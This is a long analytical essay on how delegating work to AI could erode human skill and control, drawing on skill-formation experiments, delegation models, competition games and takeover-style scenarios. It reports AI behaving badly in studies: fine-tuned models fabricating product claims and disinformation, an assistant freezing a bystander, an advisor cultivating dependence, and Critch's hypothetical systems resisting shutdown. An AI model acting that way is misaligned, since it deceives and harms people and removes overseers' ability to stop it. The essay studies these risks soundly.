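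Random assignment avoids that problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group was not significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin also sorted the AI users into six patterns of use. Average scores were 65% or more in the three patterns where people asked for explanations or otherwise kept thinking, and below 40% in the other three. These groups were small, and the programmers were not randomly assigned to them.

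In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 585 people worked on fraction problems, about half of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. When the sidebar was removed for the last three problems, the AI group solved 71% of them and the control group 77%. Within the AI group, people who had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. The team's smaller first experiment had shown a much wider gap between the AI and control groups, 57% against 74%. But it excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and some weaker participants stayed in the AI group because the AI had solved those problems for them.

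The assistants in both experiments only responded to requests. The participants lost practice because the answers were good and easy to get.

Both experiments measured how well people learned something within an hour, whereas the loan officers were already skilled. The best-known evidence on experienced workers comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a study of 19 specialists whose clinics had introduced AI to help find adenomas. In procedures done without the AI, the specialists found an adenoma 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. But the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per procedure didn't fall significantly, so the specialists may not have lost any skill. Other results are mixed too. *Epistemic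 Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI helped people while they used it and the researchers detected no later loss. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review, reports that most of the research covers individuals over minutes to weeks. The review mostly infers the effects on organisations, and nobody has yet measured how ten years of delegation affects a bank.

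### Less checking

Programmers on shared projects review each other's proposed changes before accepting them, and many of the proposals now come from AI. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written code over seven months. Between the early and late halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Written comments fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects didn't rise, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient overall.

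Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because a reviewer who had merely learned that the code was good would approve more of it but inspect it as closely as before. That inference is weak, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and the companies behind the AI systems updated them during the study. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly and concede that they can't rule out that it improved.

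It hardly matters to the bank which explanation is right. If the program is reliable, checking less is sensible, but officers who have stopped reading applications won't notice if it later gets worse. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports interviews in which people said that repeated success made further checking seem less worthwhile, and some had deliberately cut back. One started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. An obvious mistake can therefore restore attention, but people get no such reminder from a program that makes few mistakes or makes them where nobody looks.

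The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in on the rare occasions it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same is happening to people who supervise AI agents. They point out that the European Union's AI Act requires human overseers to be able to intervene and override, but such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do so at each decision.

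Reliance can also grow in a single user's daily life. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes a driver who asks an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right, and stops checking. A year later the driver follows the route turn by turn and couldn't find the way alone. This example can support the many-systems reply because the assistant's usefulness alone built the habit. Most of the paper, however, concerns an advisor that chooses its messages to win approval over a whole series of exchanges. In one worked example, making the user more reliant wins this advisor more approval overall in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen. That case can't support the reply, because an advisor that plans to make people dependent is pursuing more than its assigned task.

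### The price of going back

Suppose the bank's program has a flaw that costs 2 million a year in bad loans, and the board looks five years ahead when deciding whether to return to human lending. In the first month, the officers still know their jobs and switching back would cost 1 million. The board would switch, because doing so avoids 10 million in losses. After ten years, the bank would have to recruit and train a new department while its lending suffered, at a cost of 20 million. The board would then have good reason to keep the program despite the same flaw, because switching back would cost more than it saved.

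*Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) argues that organisations can change their arrangements faster than they can change what people are able to do. A manager can reassign a task to a person in an afternoon, but the person may need years to become good at it. This gap grows without any resistance from the software, and even a spreadsheet would produce it if it replaced enough of what people knew.

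### A model of skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, put the feedback between skill and delegation into two equations:

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*  (1)

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*  (2)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | Human capability, from 0 to 1 | Starts at 0.8 |
| *D* | Share of tasks delegated to AI, from 0 to 1 | Starts at 0.1 |
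| *K* | Capability of the AI | 0.6 or 0.9 |
| *α* | Speed of learning | 0.05 |
| *β* | Speed of forgetting | 0.03 |
| *ε* | Capacity to learn from nothing, through education or training | 0.01 |
| *γ* | How strongly people respond to the gap between the AI and themselves | 0.5 |
| *δ* | Strength of social pressure to delegate | 0.5 |
| *D̄* | Average delegation in the population | Equal to *D* if everyone is alike |

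In equation (1), people learn from the share of tasks they still do, 1 − *D*, and forget in proportion to what they delegate. In equation (2), delegation rises when the AI is better than the person and when other people delegate. It falls when the person is enough better than the AI to outweigh the social pressure.

At the start, capability changes by 0.05 × 0.81 × 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.1, which is about +0.005 per unit of time. This is the same for both values of *K*, because the AI's capability doesn't appear in equation (1). Delegation is where the cases differ. With *K* = 0.6 it changes by 0.5 × (−0.2) × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1, or −0.0045. With *K* = 0.9 the gap of −0.2 becomes +0.1, and the result is +0.009. Following the equations forward gives these approximate values:

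| | Weaker AI (*K* = 0.6) | Stronger AI (*K* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Time 14 | Capability 0.87, delegation 0.03 | Capability 0.80, delegation 0.5 |
| Time 50 | Capability 0.97, delegation almost 0 | Capability 0.3, delegation almost 1 |
| In the end | Capability 1, delegation 0 | Capability 0, delegation 1 |

With the stronger AI, people have handed over half their tasks by time 14 but are still as capable as when they started, so a skills test at that point would give no warning of a later decline.

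Both end points are stable. Fully skilled people who delegate a little find that they do the work better themselves, so they take it back and stay in practice. People with no skill who delegate everything find that the AI does it better, so they never practise. Between the two is a tipping point where the pressures balance, but a small shift in either direction grows. Where people end up therefore depends on where they start as well as on the AI.

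Park and colleagues report a critical threshold of about *K* = 0.85, based on simulations of 100 people with random variation. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but ended at 0.59 when *K* was 0.85 and at 0.16 when *K* was 0.90. The equations alone have no special value at 0.85. In them, both outcomes are stable for every *K* below 1, and the skilled outcome stops being stable at *K* = 1. From the starting point used here, the switch between outcomes comes near *K* = 0.75.

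This last feature is a problem for the model. Park and colleagues estimate *K* by dividing an AI's benchmark scores by those of human experts, which gives 0.96 for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and stronger AIs have been released since. Taken literally, the equations predict that people will lose nearly every skill the benchmarks cover. Yet chess programs have been better than any human for decades, and people still play and improve, because they enjoy chess and nobody pays them to find the best move by any means. Equation (2) leaves out such motives, so it fits paid work, such as banking, better than hobbies like chess.

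The evidence for the model is also weaker than it appears. Park and colleagues chose the forgetting rate in each of four fields to match a single observed decline, which is always possible with one adjustable number. One of the four declines is the disputed colonoscopy result. The researchers also fitted equation (1) to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, but they used internet adoption in place of AI delegation and did not test equation (2). They acknowledge that the threshold follows from the form of the equations and that nobody has observed it.

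### Whether lost skill can return

Park and colleagues call the dependent state practically irreversible, and say that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Recovery is slow because the factor *H* + *ε* in equation (1) makes learning roughly proportional to the skill that remains. If *ε* were zero, a person with no skill could never learn anything, even with the AI switched off.

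That can't be true of people, since everybody begins life unable to read or judge a loan. The model therefore includes *ε*, and even a small value makes a large difference. Suppose capability is 0, *ε* is 0.01, and people stop delegating altogether. Park and colleagues' supplement puts the time to reach 0.5 at about 2,000 units, but solving equation (1) gives about 92. The larger figure is too high because it doesn't account for learning speeding up as skill grows. Under full delegation, the same equation gives about 130 units for capability to fall from 0.5 to 0.01, so recovery is faster than the decline. Another part of their paper agrees better with the equation, giving a recovery time of 78 units, or 28 if *ε* is 0.25.

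Unlike a lone person, a society can also teach its beginners through other people's skill, books and perhaps AI tutors, so their progress doesn't depend on what they already know. The bank could hire a retired officer from another bank to teach. Recovery would be much harder if nobody anywhere still had the skill and nobody had written it down, and much of what experts know is never written down. Recovery might also come too late, since a country whose automated power grid has just failed can't wait four years for a class of engineers to graduate.

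Schools alone don't prevent dependence in the simulated society. Park and colleagues replaced 2% of the population with newcomers at each step. Even when all the newcomers arrived with a capability of 0.5, the population still became dependent, though more slowly. The newcomers faced the same capable AI and social pressure, so they delegated too and forgot what they had learned. Full delegation removes the learning term from equation (1) whatever the value of *ε*.

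The claim of irreversibility therefore needs a different basis. People can regain skill if they stop delegating for long enough, but in the model they have no reason to stop. Dependence would become permanent if something kept delegation high even after people came to regret it.

### Path dependence

A separate model reaches a similar picture without social pressure. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, write *θ* for a learner's skill and *p* for the share of tasks the learner delegates:

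d*θ*/d*t* = *θ*(1 − *θ*)[(1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) − Δ*pθ*]

d*p*/d*t* = *κp*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *θ*)² − (1 − *θ*ₐ)²]

Here *θ*ₐ is the AI's skill, Δ sets how fast unused skill decays, and *κ* sets how fast habits of delegation change. The squared terms measure how far the learner and the AI fall short of perfect work. Delegation grows when the learner falls further short than the AI.

Two hypothetical learners each have a skill of 0.5, equal to the AI's, and one delegates 30% of tasks to it while the other delegates 40%. Δ is 2, Huang and Vishnoi's default value. If those shares never change, the learners' skills settle fairly close together, at 0.54 and 0.43. If the learners instead adjust how much they delegate based on results, the one who starts at 30% gets enough practice to improve a little, overtakes the AI, delegates less, and ends up fully skilled. The one who starts at 40% slips slightly behind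 the AI, delegates more, and ends up with no skill. At this level of skill, the dividing line between these outcomes is delegating one third of tasks.

The outcomes split because people respond to performance. Forgetting alone would leave each learner at a single predictable level. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a more skilled AI moves the dividing line down, so more starting points lead to low skill. They also show that a learner who is less skilled than the AI can do better work with it at first but end up doing worse than they would have without it. They saw the same general pattern when they allowed for several skills or for AI that is better at some tasks than others.

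In the model, a person with no skill never learns, because the factor *θ*(1 − *θ*) stops all learning at zero. Huang and Vishnoi use this factor for mathematical convenience and don't claim that human learning works this way, so the result isn't evidence that a real person with no skill would stay that way. In a variant where people learn something by studying the AI's work, skill in the low outcome settles above zero.

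Both models represent the AI as a single fixed number, so it can't persuade anyone, hide its mistakes or resist replacement. People can still end up dependent on it. This shows that this kind of trap doesn't require the AI to have any agency, though the models don't show how common such traps are.

### What conversations with an assistant show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the study mainly measured the potential for each of these. For example, an assistant that confirms a user's delusion creates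 potential for distorted beliefs, and one that writes every message a user sends their partner creates potential for distorted action.

Language models rated the conversations on a four-level scale from none to severe, so people didn't have to read private chats. In a validation set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard, because a rating of mild counts as a match when the human chose moderate.

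Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. The researchers also found signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting having sent a message the assistant drafted. These signs appeared in 0.048% of conversations for distorted beliefs and 0.018% for distorted actions. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

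Users usually asked the assistant to confirm a suspicion or tell them what to write, and it did. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Their share also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the assistant, its users or the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed. An assistant could produce the same pattern without wanting influence if it gives people what they ask for and developers train it partly on users' approval.

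The study can't show whether societies are losing control, because Sharma and colleagues counted conversations with one product, didn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next, and left out the decisions that firms and ministries automate. Their definition of disempowerment also doesn't cover the bank's problem. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered. The bank's directors may likewise have accurate beliefs and act on their own values every time they renew the program's licence. In that case they would score zero on every measure in the study, even though they couldn't lend without the program.

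### The right to revoke and the ability to do so

A natural objection is that delegation is a use of power. An owner who hires a manager still controls the company, because the owner can dismiss the manager. On this view, people who hand tasks to AI likewise get more done and keep the right to change their minds.

The objection is correct that delegation leaves the right to revoke intact. The right comes from rules, such as a contract that lets the bank cancel the program at a month's notice. But the bank can use that right in practice only if somebody notices that the program is doing badly, something else can do the work, and the bank can survive the change. Delegation weakens each of these conditions, so the board can be left with a legal right it is unable to use.

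A bank could replace a bad lending program without anyone there knowing how to judge a loan by hand, just as an owner can replace a manager without knowing the manager's job. But the board must still be able to tell a good program from a bad one. People may get better at this with practice, and Heydari allows that delegation can build skill in supervising while skill in doing the work declines. However, Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell furthest behind the others at finding errors, which is the skill a supervisor needs most. Replacing one program with another also leaves the loan decisions with an AI system rather than returning them to people.

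Another reply is that people who delegate one skill have time to develop others. Park and colleagues tested this by adding a second skill to their model. When the AI was poor at the second skill and people spent all the time they saved on it, their total capability rose slightly above where it had been, but they lost both skills once the AI was good at both.

How much power people keep therefore depends on how difficult and expensive it would be to use. A ministry with no rivals could run a training programme alongside its software for ten years and then take its decisions back, and a public that cared enough could make it do so. The recovery would be slow and expensive, but because the loss would not be permanent, it would not amount to disempowerment, regardless of whether a voluntary handover can count as such. Recovery would be harder for the bank because it has competitors.

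## Why competition keeps firms and states delegating

Suppose the bank's board pays to train loan officers and puts them back in charge of lending. They take a week to decide an application that a rival's program decides in a second, and their salaries raise the price of every loan. Borrowers who want quick, cheap loans go to the rival. The board can't afford to keep people in charge of lending unless the rival does the same.

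### Two banks

Two hypothetical banks, A and B, compete for the same borrowers. Each can keep having people review its loans or delegate lending to a program. The table gives their yearly profits in millions, with A's first.

| | B keeps review | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| A delegates | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

Delegating earns A 12 instead of 10 if B keeps review, and 8 instead of 6 if B delegates, so A does better by delegating either way. B faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both delegate and earn 8 each, although they would earn 10 each if both kept review.

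With the same payoffs, a bank that later restores review alone would cut its profit from 8 to 6. Lost skill makes even a joint return to review harder. If each bank had to spend 3 on rebuilding its lending department, returning together would earn each of them 10 − 3 = 7 in the first year, less than the 8 they already earn.

Nothing in the table depends on the AI having goals. The banks would face the same choice if the program were a spreadsheet that picked good borrowers. This route therefore passes the test for routes without a strong agent.

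A regulator can solve this problem by fining banks more than 2 for delegating. With a fine of 3, a bank that delegates earns 9 instead of 10 if its rival keeps review, and 5 instead of 6 if its rival delegates. Both banks therefore keep review, so neither pays the fine and each earns 2 more than it did without the rule. A promise between the banks would not work as well, because each would still gain 2 by breaking it.

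Banks that compete year after year can avoid this outcome another way. Each can keep review as long as the other does, and delegate permanently once the other stops. A bank that delegates first then earns 12 in the first year and 8 in every later year, instead of 10 every year. Keeping review is worthwhile if a bank values each year's profit at least half as much as the previous year's. Rivals can keep prices high in a similar way without agreeing to do so. But mutual restraint is easier for two banks that watch each other closely than for two hundred.

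So far, the banks have been worse off when both delegate. Suppose instead that they earn 11 each when both delegate, because the software saves so much money. They now prefer that outcome and will lobby against the fine. Loan officers still lose their say, as do applicants who could once argue their case with a person, but the banks' profits don't reflect that loss. The fine also has to be larger, because a bank whose rival delegates now gains 5 by following. A fine of 3 would keep both banks on human review only if each expected the other to stay there.

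### More firms

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model the dilemma for any number of firms. Each firm chooses what share of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the firm money, but the worker who did it then has less to spend, which reduces sales across the industry. The firm that automates keeps all of the savings but bears only its share of the lost sales.

Each firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its work, where *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* the lost sales per task, *N* the number of firms and *k* the rate at which further tasks become harder to automate. The firms would earn the most together by each automating a share (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. Suppose a worker costs 1 per task and the AI 0.3, so that *s* is 0.7. Displaced workers recover 30% of their income and would have spent half of the lost income in the industry, so *ℓ* is 0.35. If *k* is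 1, a monopolist automates 35% of its tasks, two competing firms automate about 53% each, and ten firms about 67% each, while the joint optimum stays at 35%.

The firms can foresee this and still automate at the higher rate, because doing so earns each firm more whatever the others do. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, better AI widens the gap, and neither a universal basic income nor a tax on capital income closes it. A tax on each automated task closes it if the tax equals the part of the lost sales that falls on other firms. In the example, that tax is 0.175 per task with two firms and 0.315 with ten.

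This result is theoretical and depends on displaced workers staying poorer. If they all found equally well-paid work, *ℓ* would be zero and no firm would automate too much. The firms also choose only once, so they cannot reward restraint over time. And because the model measures damage in sales, people's loss of influence would not count as damage if they kept their incomes.

### Processes that continue whoever takes part

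It makes little difference who runs bank A. A director who values human judgement can keep the loan officers and earn 6 until the shareholders replace her or the bank fails. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) calls this kind of situation a robust agent-agnostic process. Such a process tends to reach the same outcome whichever participants carry out its steps, and it recovers from disturbances. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people can lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the rest keep going and the stray catches up.

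Andrew Critch's main example is a "production web" of companies. Competing suppliers sell software that advises managers and soon does their jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another in materials, construction and robots, until they can operate without anyone outside the web. Goods become so cheap and plentiful that nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people want to stop the web, they depend on it for their basic needs. It eventually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

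In Critch's second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks keep up with the companies by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries grow rich by loosening their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. All three versions end the same way. Critch attributes this to a control loop in which competition favours faster production, so faster participants replace any that slow down. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who contributed to the idea, adds that one should look at the structure of the market, such as whether it has monopolies, regulation or unions, rather than at particular firms.

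Critch wrote the versions to end alike, so they illustrate the idea but aren't evidence for it. The first half of the story requires only useful software and rivals, not a strongly agentic system. The second half does seem to involve strongly agentic systems, because the companies' real objectives are hidden in the software's trained parameters and their "well-defended" facilities keep running after people want them stopped.

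Suppose instead that every company's software did what its board wanted. It is then hard to see why companies would let their own directors run out of water, since keeping people alive would take only a small part of such a productive economy. One answer is that the boards would give up control themselves. A company whose board reviews its software every week moves more slowly than one whose board does so once a year, so each board cuts back its reviews, though it wishes the others wouldn't. This makes a loss of control plausible without a strongly agentic system. It explains extinction less well, because directors who were running out of water would have every reason to intervene, provided that somebody could still carry out their decisions.

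States face similar pressure. Critch describes two countries that each build a system to detect attacks and threaten to annihilate the other if it attacks. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other people read the warnings but have public orders to retaliate. A false alarm leads to the same war in both versions. People can be part of the process without being in control of it if rivalry between the countries has already fixed what they must do.

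Such processes need not be harmful. Critch lists companies' "racing to the bottom" on safety as one of these processes, but he cites later research on industries that raced to the top or the middle. He also thinks competition between providers of regulation could protect society.

### A race to build AI first

The best-known model of a race to the bottom on safety, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), predates Critch's essay. In it, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and a team can get ahead by taking fewer precautions.

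| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Number of teams | 2 or more |
| *c* | A team's capability, drawn at random | 0 to *µ* |
| *µ* | How much capability counts compared with skimping on safety | Above 0 |
| *s* | The safety level a team chooses | 0 (none) to 1 (total) |
| *e* | Enmity, or how much a team minds another team's success | 0 to 1 |

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s*, in which case the winner gets 1 and everyone else gets 1 − *e*. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster and everyone gets 0.

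Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally safe rival, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. It also raises the risk of disaster by *ε* in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, every team chooses total safety.

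Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
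| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and they are less likely to win against many rivals.

The risk is lowest in every case when teams have no information about capabilities, which surprised the researchers. In the first row, making every team's capability public lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, which gives some support to Grace, Young and Hart's suggestion that better information could slow an arms race. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks only if the second team is close behind. The benefit of making capabilities public disappears when enmity is high.

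Applied to delegation, the model's *s* can stand for the amount of human review a firm keeps. The rest of the model fits delegation less well. The race has one finishing line and one winner, while banks share a market for decades and a slightly slower bank loses only some of its customers. The disaster is a single event of an unspecified kind, so it may well involve a strongly agentic AI. It also hurts the winner, who therefore has a reason to be careful, whereas a firm that reduces human influence may lose nothing. In this respect, the model could understate how far delegation will go.

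Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, object that models of AI competition concentrate too much on winner-take-all arms races. They point out that open and proprietary AI models can coexist by specialising in different uses and prices. A market with room for several kinds of firm might also have room for one that keeps its human staff. Suppose some borrowers will pay extra for a human decision, so that a bank with human review earns 9 instead of 6 when its rival delegates. Delegating too would earn it only 8, so it keeps its human reviewers, and some people stay practised at making lending decisions.

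### Experiments with competing models

Firms adopt AI for many reasons, so it is hard to tell how much of their behaviour competition explains. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated competition using two small language models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements, and news posts for social media. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions, and in one variant also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They tested the trained models on new items and used another language model to check the results for falsehoods and other harmful content.

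These are some of the results for the variant with comments. The gain is the trained model's share of wins against the untrained version, in percentage points above 50%.

| Task and model | Gain | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresented products | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
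| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one case, a model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Neither model needed a goal of its own to do this, because training had rewarded whatever the audience liked. When real people compared product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama, they also preferred the trained model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%.

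The effect didn't fully generalize when El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of by life stories. On average, misrepresentation still rose by 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%, but disinformation in the elections task didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The design also captures only part of competition, because both versions in each training comparison came from the same model. A monopolist that trained its software on customers' reactions might have ended up with the same exaggerations.

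*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of rivalry, because it added extreme competitive pressure to debates between language models. Under pressure, the models exaggerated their own contributions, attacked one another and did worse at the task. Letting them review each other's work reduced the effect. But *The Energy Society* (2026) describes one simulation in which competition between groups helped keep language models cooperating, and another in which pressure to survive led to more cooperative societies. In the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), models given explicit permission to deceive fabricated more in a single round but did not win more often.

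None of these experiments measures what happens to people outside the contest. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures this in simulated five-by-five grid worlds. A user and a bystander each tried to reach goals, while an AI assistant trained to help the user moved boxes that could block their way. The paper defines the bystander's influence as how much its next three moves affected where it ended up, so a bystander whose every choice led to the same square had none. It compares the bystander's influence under this assistant with its influence under one that acted at random.

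They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each set of powers, and trained assistants with two different objectives. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's influence | Trained to help with the user's apparent goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
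| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but left it there, because the user never had a goal in that corner. In layouts where the assistant could freeze the bystander, it did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think the assistant trained on the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant already allowed for a bystander that moved at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

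The box in the corner is a better example for the many-systems reply than the assistant that freezes people whenever this helps its user. That assistant is using the most effective means it has, which is close to strong agency within its tiny world. Leaving a box where it stands requires only that nobody included the bystander in the task. The applicants in the banking example could lose their say in the same way.

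The study counts any fall in bystanders' influence, so the rates don't show how much they lost. The bystanders also couldn't adapt or get their own assistants, as people could. When the researchers trained an assistant to value the user's and the bystander's influence equally, bystanders gained in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed them, and saw no significant change in the rest. But the user did worse. A buyer choosing between the two assistants therefore has a reason to pick the one that ignores bystanders, and competition for customers would tend to favour it, though the experiment didn't test this.

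### How strong the pressure is so far

Firms are adopting AI more slowly than one would expect if delegating usually earned them 12 rather than 10. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports US Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US business establishments use AI, up 0.4 percentage points from the previous reading, and that 28.2% expect to use it within six months. Use exceeds 60% among computing and publishing firms, but growth has slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees. The survey covers AI use in any business function, so a shop that drafts its emails with a chatbot counts as a user, and the number that have handed over real decisions must be smaller.

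Firms have also replaced staff unevenly. US employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. These counts leave out jobs that companies don't refill and don't announce as cuts. According to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the investment bank Goldman Sachs expects the larger wave of layoffs to come later, while sceptics think bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output. If the sceptics are right, firms are under less pressure than the two-bank table assumes, since a firm that had to match its rivals' costs couldn't keep staff it didn't need.

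Firms' profits alone wouldn't show how strongly competition pushes them to delegate. In the two-bank table, delegating raises a bank's profit above 10 only if its rival holds back. Once both delegate, profit falls to 8, but a bank that stopped alone would earn even less. Flat profits could therefore mean that AI brings little advantage or that competition has passed the advantage on to customers. Researchers could distinguish these by tracking whether similar firms that refuse to adopt AI lose business, which adoption figures don't measure. Lichtenberg notes that adoption is 2.3 points above what firms predicted six months earlier, which is one sign that the pressure is stronger than they realise.

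The evidence so far supports the claim that competition pushes firms in some industries to delegate to AI, but not that firms in general are unable to refuse. The figures describe today's AI at today's prices. Because the advantage of delegating depends on the software's quality and price, the pressure could grow quickly without any change in how firms behave.

### Rules that bind every competitor

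Governments already stop rivals from competing in some harmful ways. A trucking company could deliver faster if its drivers slept less, but the law limits their hours. Because the limit applies to every company, none loses business by obeying it. A similar law could require human review of loans or tax banks that skip it. The two-bank table suggests that the banks might even welcome such a law.

A review requirement is harder to enforce than a limit on truck drivers' hours, which an inspector can check in a log. A bank can obey the requirement by hiring one officer who approves everything the program recommends. The officer may not mean to cheat; reviewers of AI-written code also approved more of it and commented less as the months went by. An inspector could add a few plainly bad applications to the pile and see whether anyone catches them. This would test the human ability the rule is meant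 to protect, but it would cost more than checking a signature, and the inspectors would need to be able to judge a loan themselves.

Firms could also try to restrain one another. Han and colleagues mention shared safety tests and the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to share extraordinary profits more broadly. Sharing profits should weaken the incentive to race, but Han and colleagues leave open when such schemes reduce competitive pressure in practice. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are more pessimistic, because in their model any firm gains by leaving a voluntary agreement. Competition law may also hinder such agreements, since regulators have good reason to distrust rivals who agree to produce less or charge more.

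AI might make agreements easier to keep. Han and colleagues review experiments in which each group member decides how much to contribute towards a common target, and everyone risks a loss if the group misses it. Groups reached the target more often when members chose or programmed software to play for them, apparently because this committed them in advance. Yet most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves, and in other experiments people who delegated to AI behaved less honestly. Using software to enforce a treaty would also hand another important decision to software.

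Agreements between states are the hardest to enforce. If one country fines its banks for delegating, borrowers and investors can move to a country that doesn't, so the payoffs in the table apply to governments as well as banks. No regulator above them can impose a fine of more than 2. A country with a large market can still put some pressure on others by requiring foreign banks to follow its rules if they want to lend there, which makes looser rules elsewhere less valuable. Such pressure works less well on armies, because a country can't make an enemy slow down its weapons by refusing to buy from it.

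An agreement may be possible even if it is difficult to reach. Competition can keep firms delegating for as long as nobody changes the rules, but disempowerment is permanent by definition, so it would also require governments to become unable or unwilling to act. Their willingness depends partly on how much they still need their citizens.

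## What happens when institutions no longer depend on people

A law requiring banks to keep human review needs a government willing to pass it. Voters can ask for such a law, and the government has reasons to listen besides the next election, because it can't run a country for long if people stop working, paying taxes and serving in the army. AI could remove those reasons by ending the government's dependence on people for labor, revenue and soldiers.

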